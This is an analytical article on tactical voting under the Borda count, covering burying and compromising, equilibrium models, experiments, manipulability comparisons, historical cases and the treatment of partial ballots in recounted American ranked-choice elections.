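With only two serious candidates, a third candidate, D, can't win outright if nobody ranks D first. Even if every voter ranks D second, D gets one point per ballot, which is the average score. But D can win with a few sincere supporters, as the forum post *5 general voting pathologies* shows. In its example, 49 of 100 voters rank the candidates A, B, D, 48 rank them B, A, D and three rank them D, A, B. Honest ballots give A 149 points, B 145 and D 6. If B's supporters bury A by ranking D second, B wins with 145 points against 101 for A. If A's supporters retaliate by burying B, D wins with 103 points, ahead of A with 101 and B with 96, even though 97 of the 100 voters sincerely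 rank D last.

### Why the Borda count rewards burying

If a ballot gives 1, s and 0 points to its first, second and third choices, moving a rival from second place to last takes s points from that rival and leaves your favourite's score unchanged. This is called burying, and it achieves nothing under plurality rule, where s is 0. *Voces Populi and the Art of Listening* calls giving the main opponent an insincerely low rank the most damaging strategy against many ranked voting methods, and finds that plurality avoids it completely.

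Plurality voters have a different incentive, which is to desert a favourite who cannot win and help their second choice beat their third. Theorists call this compromising. Swapping your top two candidates widens the second choice's lead over the third by 1 − s, which is a full vote under plurality and zero under antiplurality. The Borda count, with s = ½, rewards both strategies.

Burying becomes more powerful as the number of candidates grows. An honest voter who ranks the two front-runners next to each other gives the one they prefer a one-point lead. A voter who ranks them first and last gives the one they prefer a lead of m − 1 points, so with ten candidates it takes nine such honest voters to cancel one who buries. Every ballot has the same total number of points, so the points taken from the rival go to other candidates. Voters who bury give them to candidates who seem unlikely to win,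 and if they all choose the same one, that candidate can win.

The mathematician Warren D. Smith saw tactical voting elect a candidate nobody wanted at the NEC Research Institute, according to *Trouble in Kiribati*, a book chapter on the history of the Borda count. His manager had the scientists choose whom to hire by adding up rankings. They soon realised they should rank their favourite first and the favourite's main rivals last, and by Smith's account they elected a "non-entity". This is one participant's recollection, and he was criticising a former employer, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

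### Was the scheme only for honest men?

According to *Trouble in Kiribati*, Laplace pointed out that voters could easily manipulate the rule, and Borda replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" The remark is often quoted, but its origin is unclear. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, takes it from page 182 of Duncan Black's 1958 book on committees and elections, but Borda died in 1799. A French version also circulates, but without a source from Borda's lifetime, the remark is best treated as an anecdote.

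The complaint it supposedly answered is better documented. Daunou, a member of the learned society that elected its members by the rule, wrote that electors favoured their candidate by placing him first, which was fair, but also by deliberately putting his most dangerous competitors at the end of their lists. According to *Trouble in Kiribati*, Napoleon Bonaparte, another member, demanded in 1800 that the society stop using the method, and it did.

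### What happens when voters see it coming?

The 30 voters would regret their ballots once they saw the result. If C's supporters had known that the other two factions were burying, they would have done better to rank D last and let A or B win. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which voters' expectations are correct and none of them wants to change their ballot. Roger Myerson and Robert Weber defined such an equilibrium for large elections in 1993.

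Voters in their model know roughly how well each candidate will do. A ballot matters only if it breaks a tie for first place, so voters weigh each possible tie by how likely they think it is and how much they care who wins it. Their expectations must also match the result, and they must consider a candidate they expect to trail much less likely to tie for first than one who is ahead. The political scientist Burt Monroe extended this analysis in a 2001 conference paper, *Raising Turkeys*. He was concerned that rules such as the Borda count can leave a "turkey", a candidate whom nobody wants, in contention at equilibrium.

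The 30-voter election, enlarged to a big electorate whose three factions behave alike, shows how tactical voting can elect a candidate nobody wants. If D looks hopeless, nobody worries about a tie with D, so everyone buries rivals below D and D takes the lead. If D looks certain to win, everyone ranks D last and D scores zero. Neither expectation can be correct. Voting is in balance when all four candidates have the same expected score, which requires D to average 1½ points per ballot. This happens, for example, when three quarters of the voters rank D second and the rest rank D last.

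Voters must also be willing to divide in this way. Suppose each values their favourite at 1, each rival at u and D at 0. Let p be the chance of a tie between any given pair of A, B and C, and q the chance of a tie between D and any given one of them. Raising D from last place to second takes a point from each rival, which is worth 2p(1 − u). It also brings D two points closer to the favourite and three points closer to each rival, which costs 2q + 6qu. The two sides balance when

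p/q = (1 + 3u)/(1 − u).

If voters see almost no difference between the rivals and D (u near 0), the balance holds only if all ties are about equally likely. At u = ½, a tie between two serious candidates must be five times as likely as a tie with D. The model allows this because it doesn't fix the chances of ties among candidates with equal expected scores.

By the same reasoning, tactical voting can make a majority's least-favored candidate competitive. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 40 put A first and split evenly over second place, 30 rank the candidates B, C, A, and 30 rank them C, B, A. Sincere ballots give A 80 points and B and C 110 each. If all the supporters of B and C rank each other's candidate last, A wins with 140 points to 80 each for B and C. At equilibrium, 20 of those 60 voters put A second and all three candidates have 100 points, so A's expected score equals the others'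 even though 60% of voters sincerely rank A last.

The weak point of the analysis is that it doesn't explain how voters would find the exact mixture of honest and false ballots that keeps all the candidates level. Small errors would give a clear win to either a serious candidate or D. Even so, knowing about the danger doesn't remove it, because voters have a reason to stop burying only when D is already close to winning.

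### Can burying make voters better off?

Lehtinen reached a much more favourable conclusion using simulations. He ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions, with three candidates and 201 voters, each equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. Each voter has a utility for each candidate. Voters receive a noisy signal of the candidates' Borda scores, like an opinion poll, and use it to estimate the chance that each candidate will finish ahead of another. They vote honestly unless they expect to gain enough from a false ranking.

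A voter may expect to gain from a false ranking in two situations. If their favourite and second choice seem to be in a close race, with the third choice well behind, they may bury the second choice by ranking it last. If their favourite seems to have no chance, they may compromise by ranking the second choice first.

Lehtinen illustrates burying with a voter who values the candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. This voter puts the chance that the favourite finishes ahead of the second choice at 0.7, that the favourite finishes ahead of the last choice at 0.8, and that the second choice finishes ahead of the last at 0.7. The possible gain, weighted for how close the race is, comes to 0.24. The weighted loss from accidentally electing the worst candidate is 0.041, so burying pays by 0.199. (The article prints 0.182, because the working omits a factor from one term.)

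The voter buries if this difference exceeds a threshold that represents the voter's reluctance to vote falsely. The share of voters who cast strategic ballots is 60 to 62 per cent at a threshold of zero and 10 to 12 per cent at 0.25. Lehtinen considers 0.25 the most plausible value, given estimates from real elections.

He measures success by utilitarian efficiency, the percentage of elections won by the candidate with the highest total utility. Strategic voting raised it under nearly all his assumptions, even when the signals were poor and when some groups always voted honestly. Strategic ballots can reflect how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, which honest rankings can't. Two voters may both rank the candidates A, B, C although one likes B almost as much as A and the other can barely stand B. Only the second has much reason to bury B. A candidate whom many people like strongly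 therefore loses fewer points to burying and gains more from compromising.

Lehtinen's own results limit the finding. Strategic voting lowered the percentage of elections won by the Condorcet winner, which counts against it for anyone who judges rules by head-to-head contests. When voters could bury but not compromise, strategic voting improved total utility only if strength of feeling was strongly linked to the rankings, so that supporters of one candidate typically liked their second choice and supporters of another typically didn't. Lehtinen also reports that strategic voting raises utilitarian efficiency under most common rules, so he doesn't offer this gain as a reason to choose the Borda count over them.

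The simulations don't rule out Monroe's turkey, because none of their candidates is widely disliked. All six rankings are equally likely, so about a third of the voters put each candidate first, and the points that voters take from a rival never go to someone nearly everybody dislikes. Lehtinen's voters also treat the honest scores as a forecast, without anticipating that others will bury.

Voters who follow his decision rule improve the outcome in an evenly mixed electorate, but they elect the worst candidate in the forum post's 100-voter example. In the post, A's supporters have a utility of 9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D, and B's supporters have 9 for B, 1 for A and 0 for D. If these utilities are rescaled to 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and the voters' signals are accurate, the weighted gain from burying is about 0.62. The loss is practically zero, because D has 6 points and the other two have at least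 145 each. All 97 of these supporters therefore bury, even with the threshold at 0.25, and D wins with 103 points. D's total utility is 27 on the post's scale, compared with 492 for A and 481 for B.

### Do people bury when they get the chance?

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran what they believed to be the first laboratory test of strategic voting under the Borda count. They recruited 144 people at the University of Bonn in 2006 and put them in committees of three to choose among four options, scoring places at 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The preferences came from cash payments:

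| Player | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | b | c | d |
| B | b | a | c | d |
| C | c | b | a | d |

Honest ballots would elect b with 10 points, against 9 for a, 8 for c and 3 for d. Only player A knew the others' preferences. By ranking the options a, d, c, b, player A could cut b to 8 points and make a win, earning 14 units of the experiment's currency instead of 9, a gain worth €1.50. The ballot was risky because c would be only one point behind a. If player B then swapped a and c by mistake, c would win and player A would get only 3 units.

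In half of the sessions player A voted at the same time as the others, and in the other half player A saw their ballots first. Kube and Puppe also varied the payments, so that either a or b gave all three players the same amount. The table shows how often player A used an available chance to change the winner for the better:

| What player A knew | Equal payments under a | Equal payments under b |
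|---|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Their preferences and their ballots | 50.0% | 52.4% |

Certainty influenced votes far more than fairness did. When player A knew only the preferences, 47 per cent of the ballots moved b, the likely winner, to first place. Several players explained that they wanted to avoid getting their third or fourth choice. Many of the false ballots therefore reinforced the honest result instead of overturning it. Overall, players in the informed role voted honestly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those without information.

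Kube and Puppe regard one half as an upper bound for real elections, because these are more complicated and less certain. That is doubtful where voters are organised. The experiment measured how readily individuals find the strategy by themselves. Player A acted alone, for a small sum, and learned the results only at the end of the session, whereas a parliamentary party can agree on a ballot, see the result and try again. *Strategic voting and the borda method* (Ludwin, 1978) argues that even large electorates can learn to vote strategically, because campaign managers can work out the best ballot from opinion polls and tell their supporters how to vote.

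### Is the Borda count worse than other rules?

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that when at least three candidates can win, every rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. Theorists therefore compare rules by how often voters can manipulate them.

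In *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), Green-Armytage simulated eight voting rules, generating voters' preferences in three ways. He measured how often a group of voters of any size could get a result they all preferred by changing their ballots together. The Borda count was among the four most vulnerable rules, with approval voting, range voting (which adds up ratings) and Coombs's method. Instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable. Plurality was the most vulnerable to compromising, in which voters insincerely rank a candidate higher to help that candidate win.

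In *Susceptibility to manipulation*, Saari considers what small groups of voters can do and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that, among scoring rules for three candidates, the Borda count is the least open to manipulation by such groups, while plurality and antiplurality do much worse. One reason may be how far a single false ballot can shift the gap between two candidates. If a first place scores 1 point and a second place scores s, burying shifts the gap by s and compromising shifts it by 1 − s. The larger of these shifts is smallest under the Borda count, where s = ½ and both equal half a point.

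The two results are compatible. When a race is close enough for one ballot to matter, a lone voter has less leverage under the Borda count than under plurality. But a large faction can change a rival's score by hundreds of points while still ranking its favourite first, so the race doesn't have to be close. Green-Armytage's measure is therefore the relevant one for elections with organised parties.

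Restricting which ballots voters can cast would remove the problem. In *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi studied which restrictions work. The basic case allows only one ranking and its rotations, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A voter who sincerely holds A, B, C would need the ballot A, C, B to bury B, but it isn't allowed. The ballot C, A, B leaves A's lead over B at one point but turns A's two-point lead over C into a one-point deficit. No real electorate has preferences this restricted, so the result mainly shows how little freedom voters need before burying becomes possible.

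### Does hard arithmetic protect the rule?

Computer scientists have proposed another defence. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (2022) summarises their argument that a rule voters can manipulate in principle is still nearly safe if no computer could find the right false ballot in a reasonable time.

The Borda count offers no such protection against a single voter who knows the other ballots. The voter ranks their favourite first, then the rivals from lowest total to highest. Suppose six ballots have given P 10 points, X 11, Y 9 and Z 6. The voter's honest ballot, P, X, Y, Z, produces a tie between P and X at 13. The ballot P, Z, Y, X leaves X on 11 and Y on 10, so P wins with 13.

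Two voters working together face a harder problem. Each must rank every candidate, and the points a rival gets from their two ballots must not be enough for it to catch the candidate they favour. In 2011 two research groups independently proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard, even for two voters whose votes carry equal weight.

This protection is weak in practice. The proof concerns elections with very many candidates, and with five or six a computer can try every combination. In tests by Narodytska and her colleagues, simple planning methods found the best possible plan in almost all random Borda elections. Most importantly, a faction doesn't need the best plan. Daunou's colleagues and the NEC scientists ranked their main rivals last, which takes no calculation.

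### Kiribati, Nauru and Slovenia

In 1979, the Pacific island republic of Kiribati began using a form of the Borda count to decide who could run for president. Members of the legislature each ranked four candidates, and the three or four with the most points went on to a popular election under plurality rule. In 1991, according to *Trouble in Kiribati*, the government's faction ranked its most serious rival, Tewareka Tentoa, last. Teatao Teannaki became president. An observer quoted there wondered how long people would tolerate a system that eliminated popular candidates "through backroom political maneuvering". A new law ended the method in October 2002.

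In a simplified version of such an exclusion, forty legislators rank five candidates, and the top four go before the public. The government's 22 members favour G and the opposition's 18 favour P. Each side's true second choice is the other's candidate, and both sides split evenly among the minor candidates X, Y and Z.

| Who buries | G | P | X, Y and Z, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 142 | 138 | 40 |
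| The government | 142 | 72 | 62 |
| Both sides | 88 | 72 | 80 |

If only the government buries P, P falls far behind G but still gets on the ballot. If the opposition retaliates by burying G, it raises the scores of X, Y and Z above P's. P, the candidate the majority feared most, then has the lowest Borda score of the five and is the only one excluded, although 18 of the 40 legislators rank P first and the other 22 honestly rank P second.

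Nauru, another Pacific republic, adopted the Dowdall vector in 1971 and still uses it. Under this rule, D narrowly loses the election with 30 voters even when all three factions bury. D's thirty second places are worth 15 points, while A, B and C each get 15.83 from ten first, ten third and ten fourth places. D loses because a second place is worth only half as much as a first. But with four factions of ten voters, an unwanted fifth candidate whom everyone ranks second wins by 20 points to 17.83.

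Dowdall scoring also reduces the damage that one voter can do. With ten candidates, moving a rival from second place to last takes away 0.4 points, or 44 per cent of the gap between first and last place, compared with 89 per cent under the Borda count. Roland Kun, a former member of Nauru's parliament, has described another tactic, in which factions run "buffer candidates" who don't expect to win, to push down their main competitors' totals. Researchers have done little work on how often this succeeds.

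Slovenia still uses the Borda count for two of the 90 seats in its National Assembly, one for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian minority. Voters for these seats don't have to rank everyone, and only about 42 per cent give a second preference. A voter who wants to hurt a rival can leave the rival off the ballot without giving points to a candidate nobody wants.

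## What happens when voters rank only some of the candidates?

Like Slovenia's minority voters, who stop after one or two names, many Irish voters ranked only some of the candidates in the 1992 general election. Narodytska and Walsh, in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, report that only 8.3 per cent of voters in Dublin North ranked all 12 candidates, and half ranked four or fewer. In Dublin West, 12.7 per cent ranked all nine. Ireland counts its ballots by a different method, but an organiser of a Borda count would face the same ballots. The rule as Borda described it gives points for places on a complete ranking, so the organiser has to decide how to score a partial ballot.

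### Three ways to count a partial ballot

Suppose a voter ranks only k of the m candidates. The three common ways to score such a ballot are easiest to compare when a complete ballot gives m points for first place and 1 for last.

- **Full points:** the ranked candidates get m, m − 1 and so on, as they would on a complete ballot. The others get 0.
- **The modified count:** the ranked candidates get k, k − 1 and so on down to 1. The others get 0.
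- **The averaged count:** the ranked candidates get full points, and the others share the remaining points equally, which gives them (m − k + 1)/2 each.

Here is what a ballot is worth if it ranks A, B and C, in that order, and leaves out D and E:

| Treatment | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full points | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Modified | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Averaged | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1½ | 1½ | 15 |

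According to Kamwa's *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect* (2021), Slovenia and Kiribati use full points, and the Irish Green Party uses the modified count to choose its leader. The British philosopher Michael Dummett proposed the averaged count in 1997.

The choice of how to score incomplete ballots can matter even with three voters. *The Borda Class*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, gives an example in which one voter ranks A above B, another names only B, and the third ranks C, D, A, B.

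| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full points | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Modified | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Averaged | 8 | 8 | 7½ | 6½ |

B wins under full points, ties for first place under the averaged count and ties for last place under the modified count.

The choice of scale also starts to matter, because adding a point to every place gives nothing to unranked candidates. Terzopoulou and Endriss, Kamwa, and *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) all count full points from m − 1 down to 0. On that scale, a candidate left off the ballot gets the same score as one ranked last. On the scale from m to 1, the candidate left off gets one point less. The modified and averaged counts produce the same gaps between candidates on either scale.

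### Which guarantees survive?

With complete ballots, the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. To see how partial ballots affect this guarantee, suppose that two of four voters name only A, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, B, A. Every head-to-head contest is a draw, including B against C, because A's supporters express no preference between them. If a fifth voter ranks B, C, A, then A loses to both B and C by 2 votes to 3.

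| Treatment | Four voters (A, B, C) | Five voters (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Full points | 8, 5, 5 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Modified | 4, 5, 5 | 5, 8, 7 |
| Averaged | 8, 8, 8 | 9, 11, 10 |

The five-voter election comes from *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025). Full points elect A, although three of the five voters put A last and A loses head-to-head to both rivals. On the 2-1-0 scale B would win, with 5 points to 4 each for A and C. The failure is harder to produce on that kind of scale, but it can still happen. In a nine-voter example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, four voters name only A, and the other five rank all four candidates with A last. On the 3-2-1-0 scale A wins with 12 points, while each rival gets 10 from the five complete ballots.

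The averaged count keeps the guarantee. Fox and Bruyns prove this by replacing every ballot with two complete ones. If a ballot is already complete, they use it twice. If it is partial, they keep the ranked candidates at the top of both new ballots, then add the unranked candidates in some order on one and in the opposite order on the other. An unranked candidate gets m − k + 1 points from the two ballots combined, twice what it gets under the averaged count. So every candidate's total doubles and the winner stays the same.

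The head-to-head margins double as well. If the voter ranked at least one of two candidates, both new ballots keep the voter's preference between them. If the voter ranked neither, the new ballots put the two in opposite orders and cancel out. A Condorcet loser therefore remains one in the new election, where all ballots are complete, so it can't win. For the same reason, a Condorcet winner can't finish last under the averaged count.

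The modified count gives weaker protection against electing a candidate who loses to every rival. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B, five name only B and five name only C. A loses to each rival head-to-head by 4 votes to 5 but wins the count with 12 points to their 11 each.

However, it can never elect a majority loser, a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank last. If such a candidate A won, we could complete every partial ballot, placing A directly below the ranked candidates if the voter left A out. A would gain at least as many points on each of these ballots as any rival, so A would still win, and the same majority would still rank A last. But the Borda count never elects a majority loser when all ballots are complete.

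Incomplete ballots also make a low score harder to interpret. If five voters name only A, two rank B, C, A and two rank C, B, A, then A has a majority of first places and beats each rival by 5 to 4. Yet A comes last under the modified count, with 9 points to 10 each for B and C. Giving full points to the first choice on a short ballot can also put a Condorcet winner last. If two voters rank A, B, C, two rank A, C, B, three name only B and three name only C, then A beats each rival by 4 to 3 but scores 12 points, while B and C score 15 each. Only the averaged count still guarantees that the candidate with the lowest score is not the Condorcet winner.

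Finding the Borda loser of a real election therefore means first choosing how to score partial ballots. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) uses three Borda variants for elections with partial ballots, and omits the candidate with the most last places from those results.

### Recounting 421 American elections

Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-ballot elections from 2004 to 2023, ranging from school boards and city councils to presidential primaries. They removed repeated names and skipped ranks, and if a voter gave several candidates the same rank, they ignored that rank and everything below it. They also dropped write-in candidates, who never received more than 1.6 per cent of first-place votes.

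Besides the three treatments, they tested two variants that give more weight to the top of the ballot. With six candidates, the exponential count gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the quadratic count gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Both divide the points for unranked candidates as the averaged count does. With three candidates, both give 4, 2 and 1 points, the same rule as (1, ⅓, 0).

The table shows how often each variant failed. "Never" means that the failure is impossible under that variant.

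| Failure | Elections in the base | Full points | Modified | Averaged | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority's first choice loses | 228 with a majority winner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| The Condorcet winner loses | 419 with a Condorcet winner | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| A majority loser wins | 109 with a majority loser | 1.8% | Never | Never | 0% | 0% |
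| The Condorcet loser wins | 420 with a Condorcet loser | 1.8% | 0% | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Some voters could gain by ranking fewer candidates | 421 | 46.6% | Never | 22.3% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Some voters could gain by moving a compromise candidate to first place | 421 | 10.0% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| Removing losing candidates changes the winner | 396 with ten candidates or fewer | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

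The averaged count failed to elect a majority's first choice in one of 228 elections, and full points and the modified count each failed to do so in three. The usual complaint against the Borda count, that it can defeat a majority's first choice, therefore rarely applied to these elections. It failed to elect the Condorcet winner more often, in 13 elections under the averaged count and 23 under the modified count.

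The table's figure of 1.8 per cent for Condorcet losers elected by full points looks wrong. Full points elected a majority loser in two of 109 elections, which is 1.8 per cent. All the majority and Condorcet losers that full points elected were in two-candidate races, where the majority loser is also the Condorcet loser. Full points should therefore have elected a Condorcet loser in two of the 420 elections, or 0.5 per cent.

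The rates for ranking fewer candidates and for compromising measure how often a group of voters could have elected someone they preferred to the winner by changing their ballots in these ways, not how often voters did so. A computer searched each election for such a group. The group might have needed thousands of people to act together.

The voters also cast these ballots under instant-runoff voting, where a lower choice counts only after the higher ones are eliminated, so they had no reason to think about Borda points. Fox and Bruyns expect strategic voting would have little effect on the rates in the first four rows. That seems optimistic for close elections and for full points, which give voters a strong reason to name only one candidate.

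The five variants chose the same winner in 384 of the 421 elections, or 91 per cent. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, for example, all five elect Nick Begich, who beats both rivals head-to-head but lost the actual count to Mary Peltola. All five also put Sarah Palin last, and she loses both head-to-head contests.

### Where the treatment decides the result

In San Leandro, California, two candidates ran for a city council seat in 2018.

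| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| Aguilar only | 4,332 |
| Aguilar, Thomas | 7,570 |
| Thomas only | 4,936 |
| Thomas, Aguilar | 6,422 |

Aguilar has 11,902 first places and Thomas 11,358, but with full points on the 2-1 scale, Thomas wins by 30,286 to 30,226. A ballot gives its first choice a one-point lead if it names both candidates and a two-point lead if it names only one. Aguilar has 544 more first places, but Thomas has 604 more ballots with a single name, each of which adds one extra point to the lead, so Thomas wins by 60 points.

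The scale causes the error. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, both kinds of ballot give their first choice a one-point lead, and Aguilar wins. The same change would correct the other two-candidate race in which full points elected the loser.

In Alaska's House District 6 in 2022, the Republican Sarah Vance received 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes (52 per cent) against two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant.

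| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,907 | Vance | – | – |
| 735 | Vance | Flora | Bryant |
| 318 | Vance | Bryant | Flora |
| 1,708 | Flora | – | – |
| 2,118 | Flora | Bryant | Vance |
| 382 | Flora | Vance | Bryant |
| 125 | Bryant | – | – |
| 185 | Bryant | Flora | Vance |
| 41 | Bryant | Vance | Flora |

Vance wins under full points and under the two variants with extra weight at the top. Flora wins by 92½ points under the averaged count and by 1,192 under the modified count. Nearly four fifths of Vance's supporters ranked only her, and each of their ballots puts her ahead of Flora by 3 points under full points, 1½ under the averaged count and 1 under the modified count. Most of Flora's supporters ranked a second choice, usually Bryant, and each of those ballots puts Flora 2 points ahead of Vance under both the averaged and modified counts. Without Bryant, Vance would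 beat Flora by 5,001 votes to 4,393.

In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York, no treatment of partial ballots elects the candidate who beat both of the others head-to-head. Donovan Richards beat Elizabeth Crowley by 92,222 votes to 91,153 and also beat Jimmy Van Bramer, but all five variants elect Crowley. Her lead over Richards is 432 points under full points, 1,011 under the modified count, 1,789½ under the averaged count and 1,597½ under the other two. She wins because she beat Van Bramer by 66,046 votes, while Richards beat him by only 60,329. B passed A in the same way in Condorcet's 81-voter election, with C in Van Bramer's place.

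Partial ballots caused the largest reversal in the 2022 election for Oakland's school board in District 4. The head-to-head contests form a cycle: Hutchinson beats Resnick, Resnick beats Manigo and Manigo beats Hutchinson. Here are the scores when a complete ballot is worth 2, 1 and 0:

| Treatment | Hutchinson | Resnick | Manigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full points | 23,743 | 24,517 | 23,123 |
| Averaged | 26,536 | 26,603½ | 26,156½ |
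| Modified | 21,416 | 20,777 | 21,277 |

Resnick wins under two treatments and comes last under the third, the modified count. Resnick had the most first places, but 37 per cent of the voters who ranked Resnick first named nobody else, compared with 28 per cent of Hutchinson's and 23 per cent of Manigo's. The modified count gives such ballots much less weight. The voters' views of Resnick are the same in every row, so the last place reflects the counting rule as much as the candidate.

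### Should a short ballot count for less?

Voters truncate a ballot when they leave off candidates they could have ranked. Narodytska and Walsh quote an account in which members of the French Academy had learned to manipulate Borda's rule this way. Under full points, a coalition that wants to elect P does best if each member ranks only P. The coalition then avoids the hard problem of planning complete ballots.

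With three candidates on the 2-1-0 scale, we can see what a voter who ranks X, Y, Z achieves by naming only X:

| Ballot | X's lead over Y | X's lead over Z |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 1 | 2 |
| X only, full points | 2 | 2 |
| X only, averaged | 1½ | 1½ |
| X only, modified | 1 | 1 |

If ranked candidates keep their full points and unranked candidates get none, a voter can help the candidates they rank by leaving the others off the ballot, without weakening any ranked candidate against anyone. The averaged count gives each unranked candidate the average of the remaining points. If a voter who prefers X to Y and Y to Z ranks only X, this helps X against Y but hurts X against Z. Under the modified count, which gives fewer points to the top candidate when the voter ranks fewer candidates, leaving candidates unranked never widens any candidate's lead over one the voter likes less, so it can't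 help anyone the voter prefers to the winner overtake that winner.

Kamwa calculated how often voters can change the result in their favour by truncating their ballots, assuming three candidates, a very large electorate and the anonymous model of random ballots. For the Borda count, they can do so in 37.1 per cent of elections under full points, 17.8 per cent under the averaged count and none under the modified count. *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* confirms that the modified count is immune. In the American elections, the first two figures were 46.6 and 22.3 per cent, so full points were about twice as vulnerable as the averaged count in both tests.

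Eliminating low scorers round by round removes the immunity to truncation, because a truncated ballot can change who survives to the next round. Even with the modified count's treatment of partial ballots, Kamwa finds that voters can benefit from truncation in 4.8 per cent of elections under Baldwin's rule and 1.6 per cent under Nanson's. With full points, the rates are 6.0 per cent under Baldwin's rule and 12.2 per cent under Nanson's.

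Peter Emerson of the de Borda Institute, who has campaigned for consensus voting in Northern Ireland, is the modified count's main advocate. He argues, most recently in *Democracy is for everybody, not just a majority* (Emerson, 2026), that it gives voters a reason to rank options from the other side of a political divide. In a vote on five options, someone who names only one gives it 1 point, while someone who ranks all five gives their favourite 5, and ranking the others never harms the favourite. Emerson wants politicians to have to look for the best compromise, and regards a voter who refuses to rank opponents as having chosen to have less say.

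Emerson credits Borda himself with the modified count. Borda's memoir does build its scale upwards from last place, which is consistent with that claim, but all 21 voters in his example rank all three candidates, so it can't show how he would have scored a partial ballot. Emerson's earlier workshop paper, *An Electoral System to Consolidate a Regional, National and Continental Peace*, presented the rule for partial ballots as his institute's refinement of a system that Dummett had designed.

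Fox and Bruyns prefer Dummett's averaged count because every ballot then gives out the same number of points. They object that the modified count penalises people who can't rank everyone. More than a tenth of the elections they studied had over eight candidates, and a mayoral election in Easthampton, Massachusetts, had 66. Under the modified count, a voter there who ranks only the five candidates they know well gives their favourite a lead of at most five points over any rival, while one who also fills in the other 61 places at random can give a lead of 65.

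The equal totals matter less than the gaps between candidates, since only the gaps affect the result. Suppose a voter names only A among five candidates. The averaged count puts A 2½ points ahead of each rival, which is A's average lead on a complete ballot with A first. It treats the voter as having no known preference among the rest. The modified count puts A only one point ahead, as if the voter hardly preferred A to anyone. This makes sense as a penalty for refusing to compromise, but it is a poor estimate of what a voter who knows only A thinks. The averaged count is the better choice if the aim is to learn which candidates the voters rate highly and which they don't.

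The modified count encourages voters to rank more candidates, but it doesn't ensure that they rank them honestly. If 1,193 of the 3,907 people in Alaska's District 6 who named only Vance had added Bryant in second place, Vance would have won under the modified count, whether those voters liked Bryant or only wanted Flora to lose.

In the election with 30 voters and an unwanted candidate D, the modified and averaged counts both give each faction a better result against its rivals if it ranks D second and its rivals below D than if it names only its favourite. D can therefore still win. Under full points, each faction does best by naming only its favourite. A, B and C then tie on 40 points and D gets none, but the Borda count has become plurality rule because the ballots contain only first choices.
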